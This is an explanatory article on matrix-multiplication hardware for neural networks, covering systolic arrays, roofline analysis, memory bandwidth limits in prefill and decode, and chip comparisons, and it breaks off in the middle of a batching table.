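# Matrix-multiplication hardware for neural networks, from data-centre GPUs and TPUs to chips in phones and laptops

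## What does a neural network ask of a chip?

Matrix-multiplication hardware is circuitry that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once rather than one pair at a time. It is mainly used to run neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and speech transcription, because most of their arithmetic is multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The large processors in data centres now contain such circuits, and phone and laptop chips contain smaller versions.

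A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It runs in stages, or layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind of layer, every number in the new list is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the old one.

### One layer, counted

Suppose a layer takes in k numbers and gives out m. Each output has its own row of k weights, and the layer computes it by multiplying each input number by its weight and adding the products. The m rows form an m-by-k matrix, so the layer multiplies this matrix by the input vector. If n input vectors go through together, they form the columns of a k-by-n matrix, and the result is an m-by-n matrix.

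The basic step is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix produces m × n entries, each of which takes k MACs, so the whole product takes m × n × k MACs. By convention a MAC counts as two operations, so the total is 2mnk operations. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* uses the same count and lists convolutional layers (common in image recognition) and recurrent layers (an older design for text and speech) among those that rely on matrix multiplication.

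For a realistic size, take a language model. It handles text as tokens, which are typically short word fragments, and inside the model each token is a list of some thousands of numbers. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has 16,777,216 weights. One token needs one MAC per weight. If each weight occupies 8 bits, or one byte, the chip also has to read 16.8 megabytes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs a thousand times the arithmetic, but with the same weights:

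| | 1 token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 16.8 million | 16.8 billion |
| Weights read | 16.8 MB | 16.8 MB |
| Inputs and outputs, at one byte each | 0.008 MB | 8.2 MB |
| Operations per byte moved | about 2 | about 1,340 |

The last row is the job's arithmetic intensity. Every chip has a threshold intensity, called the ridge point, below which memory rather than arithmetic limits speed. Large matrix products can easily exceed that threshold, because for square matrices of side N the arithmetic grows as N³ while the data grow only as N². *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written by Google DeepMind engineers in 2025, gives this as a large part of the reason people build networks out of matrix products.

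### How much of the work is matrix multiplication?

Nearly all of the arithmetic, and a smaller share of the time.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical blocks with two parts each. The feed-forward part consists of ordinary layers like the one above. The attention part mixes information between tokens. Three matrix products give each token a query, a key and a value, and a fourth multiplies queries by keys to give a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each token's scores into proportions that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Another matrix product uses those proportions to blend the values.

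Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, found that matrix products made up 99.80% of the operations in training one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. Softmax and layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread, made up 0.17%, and simple element-by-element work made up 0.03%. The share of matrix products is similar for a different model processing a long text. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (Mickeler, Lion and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 99.43% of the operations in GPT-2 at 8,192 tokens, with softmax at 0.56%.

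On the Nvidia V100 GPUs that Ivanov and colleagues used, matrix products made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. Much of the rest went on normalisation and element-by-element steps, which do very little with each number before writing it back and so spend most of their time moving data. On the newer H100, Mickeler and colleagues found that softmax alone took 22% of GPT-2's running time. That is high for practice, because they ran attention as separate steps to time each one, whereas production software usually fuses the steps and avoids many memory reads and writes. Even when fused, softmax takes more time than its share of the arithmetic would suggest, because each H100 core can do 4,096 matrix MACs per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials.

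The share of time spent on matrix products also depends on the job. *BWTA* (2026), a paper on transformers with weights stored in very few bits, found that matrix products took much longer than the other functions in every BERT test. For the larger Llama models, this was true only when the texts were longer than about a thousand tokens and several were processed at once. A circuit for matrix products therefore speeds up the right part of the work, but with diminishing returns, because the other functions take up a growing share of the time as the circuit gets faster.

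### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights, and inference uses the finished model to produce an output. Inference needs only a forward pass, from the first layer to the last. Training starts with the same forward pass, then compares the output with the desired one to measure the error. A backward pass, from the last layer to the first, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. The training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

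The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because each layer needs two matrix products of the original size. One gives the effect of the layer's weights on the error, and the other gives the effect of its inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. The usual rule of thumb for training is therefore six operations per weight per token, two forward and four backward. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* gives a backward-to-forward ratio of 1:1 for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to supply, and 3:1 for most layers when few examples are processed together and the network has no heavy convolutions.

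By the rule, training Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Using the trained model takes about 16 billion operations per token.

Training also needs far more memory than inference. The backward pass works out each weight's effect using the number that the weight multiplied in the forward pass, so the chips have to keep every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches that layer. For a 64-layer model with lists 8,192 numbers long and 4 million tokens per step, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that keeping all of these results would take 84 terabytes. In practice engineers keep a fraction and recompute the rest. Even so, *All About Transformer Inference*, from the same source, says that training a model with 13 billion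 weights might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the bookkeeping of weight updates and around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results. For inference the same model needs 26 GB at 16 bits per weight, plus a store that grows with the length of the text.

Training runs also last weeks, while user requests need an answer in seconds or less (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

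### Prefill, decode and batches

Inference with a language model has two stages, prefill and decode, which load a chip in nearly opposite ways. In prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process all its tokens together in each layer. This multiplies a matrix by a matrix, with many operations for every byte (the right-hand column of the table). In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot work on them in parallel, and each step multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers (the left-hand column). If all the model's layers take part at every step, the chip must go through all the weights again for each token.

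Decode would be slower still if each step also reprocessed the text so far. Software avoids this by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. For Llama 2 13B and a text of 8,192 tokens, How To Scale Your Model calculates that the cache takes up 6.7 GB, about a quarter of the size of the weights.

A data centre can improve the poor ratio in decode by processing inputs from several users together, as a batch. If 32 users each need their next token, the chip can read the weights once for all 32, which raises the arithmetic per byte of weights 32-fold. But imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out that users can't share reads of the KV cache, because each has a separate one. A phone or laptop usually has one user, and so a batch of one, which matters a good deal when comparing these devices with servers.

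### Kinds of processor and memory

A CPU (central processing unit) is a processor that can run any program. It fetches values from memory, calculates with them and stores the result. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. GPUs were first used to draw images and are now also used for neural networks. A TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is a Google chip for neural networks. Its multiply-accumulate (MAC) circuits form a systolic array, a grid in which each circuit passes numbers to its neighbours. An NPU (neural processing unit) is a low-power part of a phone or laptop's main chip that runs neural networks.

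These categories overlap more than the names suggest. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* contrasts the TPU with the GPU, which it describes as a general-purpose machine that reads registers or shared memory for every calculation. Google rents out TPUs, and the comparison leaves out the matrix units, called tensor cores, in Nvidia's GPUs. The TPU also has a separate vector unit for softmax and similar functions, so it does more than multiply matrices.

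Memory comes in three main kinds. SRAM sits on the processor chip itself and is fast, but it takes up so much area that there is little of it. DRAM is the ordinary main memory of a computer, on separate chips, larger and slower. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM in stacks right next to the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. Ma and Patterson give ballpark figures for single units of DRAM in its different forms (the LPDDR type is the low-power variety common in phones and thin laptops):

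| | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W |

The HBM stack delivers 32 times as many bytes per second as either module, and more bytes per joule. Data-centre processors carry several such stacks. Ma and Patterson consider HBM infeasible for mobile devices.

### Speed and energy

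Vendors usually give an NPU's speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* defines this as twice the number of MAC units times the clock frequency, divided by a trillion. A grid of 128 by 128 MAC units, the size in many TPUs, would reach 32.8 TOPS at an assumed clock frequency of one gigahertz. Vendors normally quote TOPS for 8-bit whole numbers, and the same chip can have quite different ratings in other number formats.

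The formula uses no measurements. It assumes that every MAC unit does useful work on every tick at the highest clock speed, and it leaves out memory. Qualcomm advertises 45 TOPS for the NPU in its Snapdragon X laptop chips, but acknowledges in the same guide that a high number does not guarantee good performance and that other factors, including memory bandwidth and software, also matter. Data-centre chips fall short of their ratings too. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* reports that Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach at most 80 to 85% of their advertised peak, and TPUs close to 95%, though it was written by people then working at Google.

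A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's watts by its operations per second gives joules per operation. One TOPS per watt equals one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, per operation. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation on the chip. These figures describe older chips, with features of about 45 nanometres, so they are a better guide to the relative energy of memory access and arithmetic than to the power draw of a current product.

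On those numbers, reading the 16.8 MB of weights in the example layer takes about 2.1 million fetches and 3 to 5 millijoules. The arithmetic for one token, at 3 picojoules an operation, takes 0.1 millijoules, so nearly all the energy goes to fetching weights. For the 1,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes about 100 millijoules, while fetching the weights still takes 3 to 5 millijoules if the chip reads them only once.

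## How does a matrix unit save energy and chip area?

Even when the numbers are already on the chip, an ordinary processor spends most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. Besides moving numbers in and out, it has to read and decode every instruction. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, compared the costs in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014), for chips with features of 45 nanometres:

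| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit whole numbers | 3.1 |
| Read 64 bits from an 8 KB cache (a small SRAM for data in use) | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a 1 MB cache | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 |
| Carry out one complete add instruction | about 70 |

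The addition itself uses 0.1 of the 70 picojoules in the last row. Reading the instruction from its cache uses about 25, the registers (the few slots that hold the numbers in use) use about 6, and control circuits use most of the rest.

Processors that speed up programs by reordering instructions as they run have even more overhead. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), says that one instruction on Arm's A15, a processor design used in phones, takes 250 picojoules, while a 16-bit addition in the same 28-nanometre technology takes 0.032. Dally treats chip area as proportional to energy, which implies that the adders and multipliers take up only a tiny fraction of such a processor.

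### One instruction, many multiplications

One remedy is to make each instruction do more arithmetic. Dally assumes a fixed overhead of 30 picojoules for fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its operands, and compares four instructions of Nvidia GPUs, again at 45 nanometres. The shares below follow from those figures:

| What one instruction does | Energy of the arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead as a share of the total |
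|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiplications, summed | 6 | 83% |
| Product of two small 16-bit matrices | 110 | 21% |
| Product of two small whole-number matrices | 160 | 16% |

Tensor cores run the matrix instructions. A chip that used no instructions at all would save at most a fifth of the energy the table lists for these operations. Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion because its GPUs remain programmable, but the arithmetic behind it is simple. The table leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from more distant memory.

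### Using each number many times

The other remedy is to fetch less. If fetching a number costs F picojoules and the chip then uses it r times, each use bears F/r of the cost. An 8-bit MAC with a 32-bit running sum takes 0.3 picojoules on Horowitz's figures. It needs two bytes, a weight and an input. If every byte of each 64-bit read is useful, the break-even points are:

| Where the two bytes come from | Energy to fetch both (picojoules) | Uses of each byte before fetching costs no more than arithmetic |
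|---|---|---|
| 8 KB cache | 2.5 | about 8 |
| 1 MB cache | 25 | about 80 |
| DRAM | 325–650 | about 1,100–2,200 |

*Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) points out that memory accesses set a minimum energy per operation. Better arithmetic circuits cannot lower that minimum, so the algorithm has to change along with the hardware.

Matrix multiplication uses each input number many times. When an m × k matrix multiplies a k × n matrix, each number in the first is used in n MACs and each number in the second in m. An ordinary processor loses much of the benefit of this reuse because it fetches the operands again for every instruction, even if only from its registers. A matrix unit passes them directly from one multiplier to the next.

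### The systolic array

In *Systolic Arrays for (VLSI)*, Kung and Leiserson (1979) proposed multiplying matrices with a network of identical cells. Each cell has three registers, A, B and C. On every clock tick, it takes in new values from its neighbours, computes C + A × B, and passes the results to the next cells. Only cells at the edge exchange data with memory. "Systolic" comes from systole, the contraction of the heart that pumps blood around the body.

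Kung and Leiserson's array for multiplying two matrices was a hexagonal mesh, with both inputs and the results flowing through it in three directions. Only one cell in three along any line was active at a given time. Later rectangular grids hold one of these three sets of numbers in place and can keep every cell active. Kung and Leiserson established that short, regular connections between identical cells were enough for the whole calculation, and such connections are cheap to make on a chip.

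Kung's *Why Systolic Architectures?* (1982) turned the idea into a general argument about balancing processor speed with memory speed. If a memory delivers 10 million bytes per second, a high rate at the time, and each operation reads or writes at least two bytes, the processor can perform at most 5 million operations per second, however fast its circuits are. If each number instead passes through six cells before returning to memory, the same memory supports 30 million operations per second.

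Adding two matrices uses each number only once, so a systolic array cannot speed it up without faster memory. Memory can also limit matrix multiplication, even though it uses each number many times, if the processor fetches operands from memory for every operation. Kung therefore advises building only as much arithmetic hardware as the available bandwidth can keep supplied.

The rest of the case was about cost. Special-purpose machines sold in small numbers, so the cost of designing them mattered more than the cost of parts. A machine made of many copies of one simple cell was cheap to design and easy to enlarge.

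### A 2-by-2 example, tick by tick

Take this product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the first matrix is one input, and the second matrix holds the weights. (If inputs were written as columns, the weights would come first, but the calculation would be the same.) The grid has four cells, each already loaded with one weight: 5 and 6 in the top row, 7 and 8 in the bottom row. Inputs enter from the left. On every tick, inputs move one cell to the right and running sums move one cell down.

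The top row receives 1 on tick 1 and 3 on tick 2. The bottom row receives 2 on tick 2 and 4 on tick 3, so that each number arrives at the same time as the matching sum from the row above.

| Tick | Cell with 5 | Cell with 6 | Cell with 7 | Cell with 8 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | idle | 19 |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 | 43, 22 |
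| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = 50 | 50 |

The grid does all eight MACs in four ticks. It reads each of the four inputs and four weights from memory only once, although each is used in two MACs, and it writes no partial sums back to memory.

For m inputs on a grid of k rows and n columns, the last input enters the top row on tick m. Its effect takes k − 1 more ticks to reach the bottom row and n − 1 more to reach the last column, so the product takes m + k + n − 2 ticks. Loading the weights takes extra time, but a second register in each cell lets the next set load while the current set is in use.

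When 1,000 inputs of 128 numbers each pass through a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the grid performs 16.4 million MACs. It uses each input number in 128 MACs and each weight in 1,000, so memory delivers only 128,000 input numbers and 16,384 weights, about 144,000 numbers in all. A processor that fetched two operands for every MAC would need 32.8 million, 227 times as many.

The grid saves area for the same reason. When full, it performs 16,384 MACs per tick, but only 128 input numbers enter and 128 sums leave. If every multiplier fetched its own operands from a shared memory, that memory would have to serve 32,768 reads at once. Each simultaneous read needs its own wires across the memory, and the wiring would take up far more room than the multipliers. Doubling the grid's side length quadruples the number of multipliers but only doubles the number of connections to memory. The whole grid also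 shares one set of control circuits.

A square grid with b cells on each side uses each input b times, so doubling that reuse takes four times as many cells.

### Which numbers stay in place?

The example is weight-stationary, meaning the weights stay in their cells while inputs and sums move. In an output-stationary grid, each cell keeps the running sum for one result while inputs and weights move through the grid. The same 2-by-2 product again takes four ticks. The top-left cell computes 1 × 5 on the first tick and adds 2 × 7 on the second, giving 19. Moving the finished results out of the grid then takes additional ticks or a separate path.

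Kung worked through several versions of this choice for convolution, a related calculation that slides a short row of weights along a longer row of inputs. The choice depends partly on how wide the wires must be. The product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, and a sum of 4,096 such products can need 28. A weight-stationary grid moves these wide sums on every tick, whereas an output-stationary grid moves only the 8-bit numbers and keeps the sums in place.

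The size of the matrix matters too. A weight-stationary grid with 128 rows can add up only 128 products in one pass, so a layer that takes in 4,096 numbers needs 32 passes, and the chip has to store the partial sums between them. Kung notes that keeping results in place, as an output-stationary grid does, generally needs less input and output when there are more weights than cells. But an output-stationary grid has to stream the weights through again for every new block of inputs. A weight-stationary grid, like the one in Google's first TPU, loads a block of weights once and can run thousands of inputs past it, which suits a service with many users.

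The direction of flow also affects how busy the cells are. In Kung's designs where two streams move in opposite directions, about half the cells are idle at any moment unless the array interleaves two separate calculations. Sending both streams the same way at different speeds keeps every cell busy, but each cell then needs an extra register.

### Where a grid wastes work

In the small example, the cells were busy for only 8 of their 16 available ticks, and the rest went on filling and draining the grid. For a single product with m inputs on a k-by-n grid, the busy share is m/(m + k + n − 2). On a 128-by-128 grid, that is 80% for 1,000 inputs, 34% for 128 and 0.4% for one. With a steady supply of inputs, a chip can recover most of the loss by starting the next product while the last one drains. This recovers little when each set of weights is used for only one input, because the grid then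 spends its time loading weights.

Cells also go to waste when the matrix dimensions aren't multiples of the grid's side. A 128-by-128 matrix of weights fills a grid of that size exactly, but a 129-by-129 matrix needs four passes, and on average only 25% of the cells hold a real weight. Network designers can avoid this by choosing layer sizes that fit the grid, but they have to know the hardware in advance. A larger grid allows more data reuse but makes both problems worse.

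Matrix units are poorly suited to sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, but numbers arrive at each cell on a fixed schedule, so the cell cannot skip ahead. It can leave its multiplier idle when a zero arrives, a technique Dally dates to an Nvidia design of 2014, but this saves only energy. Saving time as well requires more hardware. SCNN, a chip design for sparse convolution that Dally also describes, stores only the non-zero numbers, calculates where each product belongs, and sends it there through a switching network. The extra hardware also uses energy, and Dally's advice on sparsity includes a warning to "beware the overhead".

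Kung limited his claims about systolic arrays to regular problems, where the same steps repeat over a large set of data. Work that branches or looks up data in an unpredictable order still needs an ordinary processor.

The registers between cells also use energy. By Dally's figures, storing a bit in a register, adding it, or moving it 10 micrometres across the chip each takes roughly a thousandth of a picojoule. Dally therefore recommends doing several steps of arithmetic between one register and the next, for example by feeding a group of multipliers into a tree of adders. But a tree's wires get longer as the number of cells grows, and long wires slow the clock, a problem Kung observed in the broadcast and collection networks of the time. Trees therefore work well in small matrix units, but large ones are better served by a grid that connects neighbouring cells. Kung warned that a very large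 two-dimensional grid might also need a slower clock to keep its cells synchronised.

### Warp and the early neural chips

Carnegie Mellon built working computers based on this idea in the 1980s. Warp, developed under Kung with General Electric and Honeywell, connected ten processors in a line. Each filled a circuit board, ran its own program and could perform 10 million floating-point operations per second. The processors worked much more independently than bare multipliers in a grid, and Warp was used mainly to process images for robot vehicles. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau and colleagues used it to train neural networks at 17 million connections (roughly, weights) per second. They also used it to train ALVINN, a small network that steered a van. Intel and Carnegie Mellon followed it in 1990 with iWarp, which put each processor on a single chip.

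Several companies made chips specifically for neural networks in the same period. Intel's ETANN, introduced in 1989, stored about 10,000 weights as electric charge and multiplied with analogue circuits. CNAPS, from the American company Adaptive Solutions, put 64 simple processors on one chip that all carried out the same instruction. Siemens's SYNAPSE-1 most resembled a modern matrix unit because its MA16 chips multiplied 4-by-4 blocks of 16-bit numbers.

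None of these lines lasted, partly because ordinary processors were getting faster quickly. From the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, designers raised clock frequencies faster than shrinking transistors alone accounted for, and *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* describes the exponential growth in power density that came with it. A special chip that took years to design could lose its lead before it had many users, while existing software ran on the next ordinary processor with little or no change. The design cost that Kung pointed out was also a problem, because few people wanted to buy these chips. The networks of the time were small, and by the late 1990s many researchers had moved to other methods of machine learning.

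Clock frequencies stopped rising in the mid-2000s because of heat. After that, doing more work per joule was one of the few ways to make a chip faster. A few years later, large neural networks required enough computation to justify special circuits.

### Why chips use the schoolbook method

All of these machines multiply matrices the way taught at school, with one MAC for every combination of row, column and position. Fewer multiplications are enough, as Volker Strassen showed in 1969 when he found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he had set out to prove that eight were necessary.

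The four entries of each matrix can themselves be matrices. A large product then splits into seven half-size products instead of eight, each of those into seven more, and so on. For n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n²·⁸¹ rather than n³. Strassen's method needs 18 additions, compared with four for the schoolbook method, but the extra additions do not affect the exponent, so theorists usually ignore them.

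On a chip, the extra additions in Strassen's method can cancel the energy saved by doing 12.5% fewer multiplications. Applying the method once to two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 8-bit numbers saves 2,048 MACs for each position in a half-size block, or about 610 picojoules on Horowitz's figures. It also adds ten additions of one-byte inputs and four of four-byte results, each of which reads two numbers and writes one. With a 1 MB memory, and assuming that a write uses as much energy as a read, these fourteen additions take about 975 picojoules. This rough estimate leaves out the memory traffic of the products that the method avoids, and careful software could merge some of the steps. The sum of two 8-bit numbers can also need nine bits, which is too many for an 8-bit multiplier, and with floating-point numbers the method tends to accumulate larger rounding errors. Software sometimes applies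 a step or two of Strassen's method to very large matrices, while the matrix unit still does the smaller products in the schoolbook way.

Theorists meanwhile kept lowering the exponent, to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 an AI-generated proof from OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 the company released another showing that it can go no lower. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The November paper also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

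For n = 4,096, the bound is about 67 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method uses 68.7 billion. The theorem therefore does not rule out a method that uses a thousandth as many multiplications at the sizes chips handle, but it does not provide one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as desired. Like Strassen's algorithm, it uses a fixed scheme to reduce the number of block products and repeats that scheme at every level. Pass calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are too large for practical use. Maier likewise concludes that the 9/4 result would not change practical computing.

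The proof does show that, for large enough matrices, arithmetic always grows faster than data, but by a much smaller margin than in the schoolbook method. At n = 4,096, schoolbook multiplication does 4,096 MACs for every entry of the result, while an algorithm that grew as n^2.25 with no hidden constant would do only eight multiplications per entry. A matrix unit running such an algorithm could reuse data very little, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting for memory.

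## Why is memory so often the limit?

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, limits how fast a matrix unit can work. The roofline model calculates how many operations a job must do per byte moved to or from memory, called its arithmetic intensity, to keep the multipliers busy.

### The roofline model

Suppose a chip can perform at most P operations per second and read at most B bytes per second. A job with W operations and an arithmetic intensity of I operations per byte has to move W/I bytes. The arithmetic takes at least W/P seconds, and the transfer takes at least W/(B × I) seconds. Even if the chip overlaps the two perfectly, the job takes as long as the slower one, so its speed in operations per second cannot exceed

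$$\min(P,\; B \times I)$$

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like a roof. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where B × I equals P. The intensity there is P/B, the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its bandwidth.

Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed the model in *Roofline* (2008) for the multicore processors of the time. One of their examples was AMD's Opteron X4, which had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate of the older X2 but the same memory bandwidth. The ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte, and a program with an intensity below 1 could gain nothing from the extra arithmetic.

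The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs can fall well below it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) timed a small Llama model on two GPUs, processing 32 texts at once in 32-bit arithmetic. The larger GPU, an H100, was slower even though its roofline was higher, because most layers produced too few results to occupy all its cores. Only the final layer, with 128,256 outputs, was big enough, and the H100 ran that layer faster than the other GPU did.

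### Ridge points of three current chips

The table gives the makers' peak ratings in petaflops (thousands of trillions of floating-point operations per second). FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats that use 8 and 4 bits per number, respectively.

| | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Tokens per reading of the weights needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
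| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 17.5 petaflops (FP8) | 19.2 TB/s | about 910 | about 460 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 petaflops (FP4) | 8.6 TB/s | about 1,170 | about 290 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1.2 petaflops (FP8) | 150 TB/s | 8 | 4 |

The last column is calculated from the two operations needed per weight for each token. An 8-bit weight therefore gives 2 operations per byte for every token processed each time the weight is read, and a 4-bit weight gives 4. This makes the column a fairer comparison than the ridge point, which depends heavily on the number format. By Nvidia's ratings, Rubin's ridge point is about 210 for 16-bit numbers and 1,820 for 4-bit ones. Nvidia also lists 50 petaflops for the chip, but that figure is for 4-bit matrices in which the hardware can skip some of the zeros.

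Ridge points can also change after a launch. Nvidia first rated Rubin's bandwidth at 22 TB/s and later cut the figure to 19.2 TB/s without changing the arithmetic ratings, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. That raised the 8-bit ridge point from about 795 to about 910.

The LPU, or language processing unit, is a design that Nvidia licensed from the start-up Groq. Its ridge point is so low because it has only a fifteenth of Rubin's arithmetic throughput and keeps its working data in on-chip SRAM, which is about eight times as fast as Rubin's HBM. But each LPU has only 500 MB of SRAM, according to Nvidia, compared with 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin GPU, so a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights would fill 16 LPUs. Nvidia therefore links hundreds of LPUs together and uses them alongside GPUs.

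### Prefill and decode on either side of the ridge

In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, the same layer, with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and one byte per number, does about 1,340 operations per byte. This is above Rubin's ridge point, so arithmetic limits the speed. The layer reaches that point at about 590 tokens, roughly a page of text. If the inputs and outputs stay on the chip and only the weights come from memory, 460 tokens are enough.

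In decode with one user, the same layer does 2 operations per byte. At that ratio, Rubin's memory can support 38 trillion operations per second, about 0.2% of the chip's rating. An LPU could reach 300 trillion, or 25% of its rating. A faster multiplier would help neither chip in this case. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) describes the same problem on Apple's computers.

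Small devices have lower ridge points, but the arithmetic intensity of decode is still far below them. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) measured models that read both images and text. It gives a ridge point of about 79 for a laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 3070 GPU in 32-bit arithmetic. On that laptop and on a small Nvidia board for robots and cameras, each token took about ten times as long in decode as in prefill.

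### The decode ceiling

When memory is the limit, a model's writing speed has a simple upper bound. Each new token requires one reading of the weights, so

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each occupies 4 GB. Apple's M5 laptop chip has a memory bandwidth of 153 GB/s (Çıtak, 2025, *Apple claims M5 runs AI models nearly 30% faster than M4*). Dividing 153 by 4 gives a ceiling of about 38 tokens per second. The ceiling would be about 19 at 8 bits per weight and just under 10 at 16 bits.

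The formula does not include peak TOPS. The model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so an NPU rated at 45 TOPS could in principle do the arithmetic for 2,800 tokens per second. At this memory bandwidth, it would spend nearly 99% of its time waiting for data. More TOPS would shorten the wait for the first token, because prefill depends on arithmetic, but would not speed up the rest of the answer. More bandwidth would speed it up. Apple's claimed gain of nearly 30% over the M4 is close to the 28% increase in bandwidth between the two chips.

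Actual speeds are lower than the ceiling because it leaves out anything else that has to come from memory and assumes that the memory runs at its full rated speed. One feature of current models also reduces the number of bytes per token, while another increases it.

### Mixture-of-experts models read fewer weights

A mixture-of-experts model splits its feed-forward layers into many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small network chooses a few experts, and the chip reads only those experts' weights and the weights that every token uses. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them per token, and the older DeepSeek-V2 uses 21 billion of its 236 billion.

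Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, argue that this suits personal computers. They say DeepSeek-V2 generates nearly 20 tokens per second on PCs with recent AI chips, while ordinary models of similar ability, with about 70 billion weights, generate fewer than 10. They work for DeepSeek and don't describe a test that produced these figures, but the ceiling formula supports the comparison. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V2 reads 10.5 GB per token and a 70-billion-weight model reads 35 GB. With a bandwidth of 153 GB/s, the ceilings are about 15 and 4 tokens per second.

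Although a mixture of experts needs less memory bandwidth, it needs more capacity. The computer has to store all the experts, because any of them may be needed for the next token. DeepSeek-V2 takes up 118 GB at 4 bits, far more than most laptops have.

### The KV cache adds bytes

For every new token, the chip also has to read the KV cache, whose size per token of text is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

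where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits the cache grows by 131 kilobytes per token. Patel and Singh calculate that it reaches 537 MB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for one of about 128,000.

On the laptop with 4 GB of weights, the shorter text lowers the maximum speed from 38 to 34 tokens per second, and the longer one lowers it to 7. At about 30,500 tokens, the cache adds as much data to read as the weights do, which halves the maximum speed to 19. The slowdown from a long document can therefore be larger than the speedup from changing the chip.

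Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values, which cuts the cache to a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. DeepSeek-V3 shrinks the cache further by storing a compressed version of the keys and values. Zhao and colleagues report that its cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, even though that model has fewer weights.

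### Why batching needs other users

The effect of batching on decode is easiest to see with Llama 3 8B on one Rubin GPU, with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. The speeds below are ceilings calculated from the bytes read and the rated bandwidth:

| Users | Text per user (tokens) | Bytes read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
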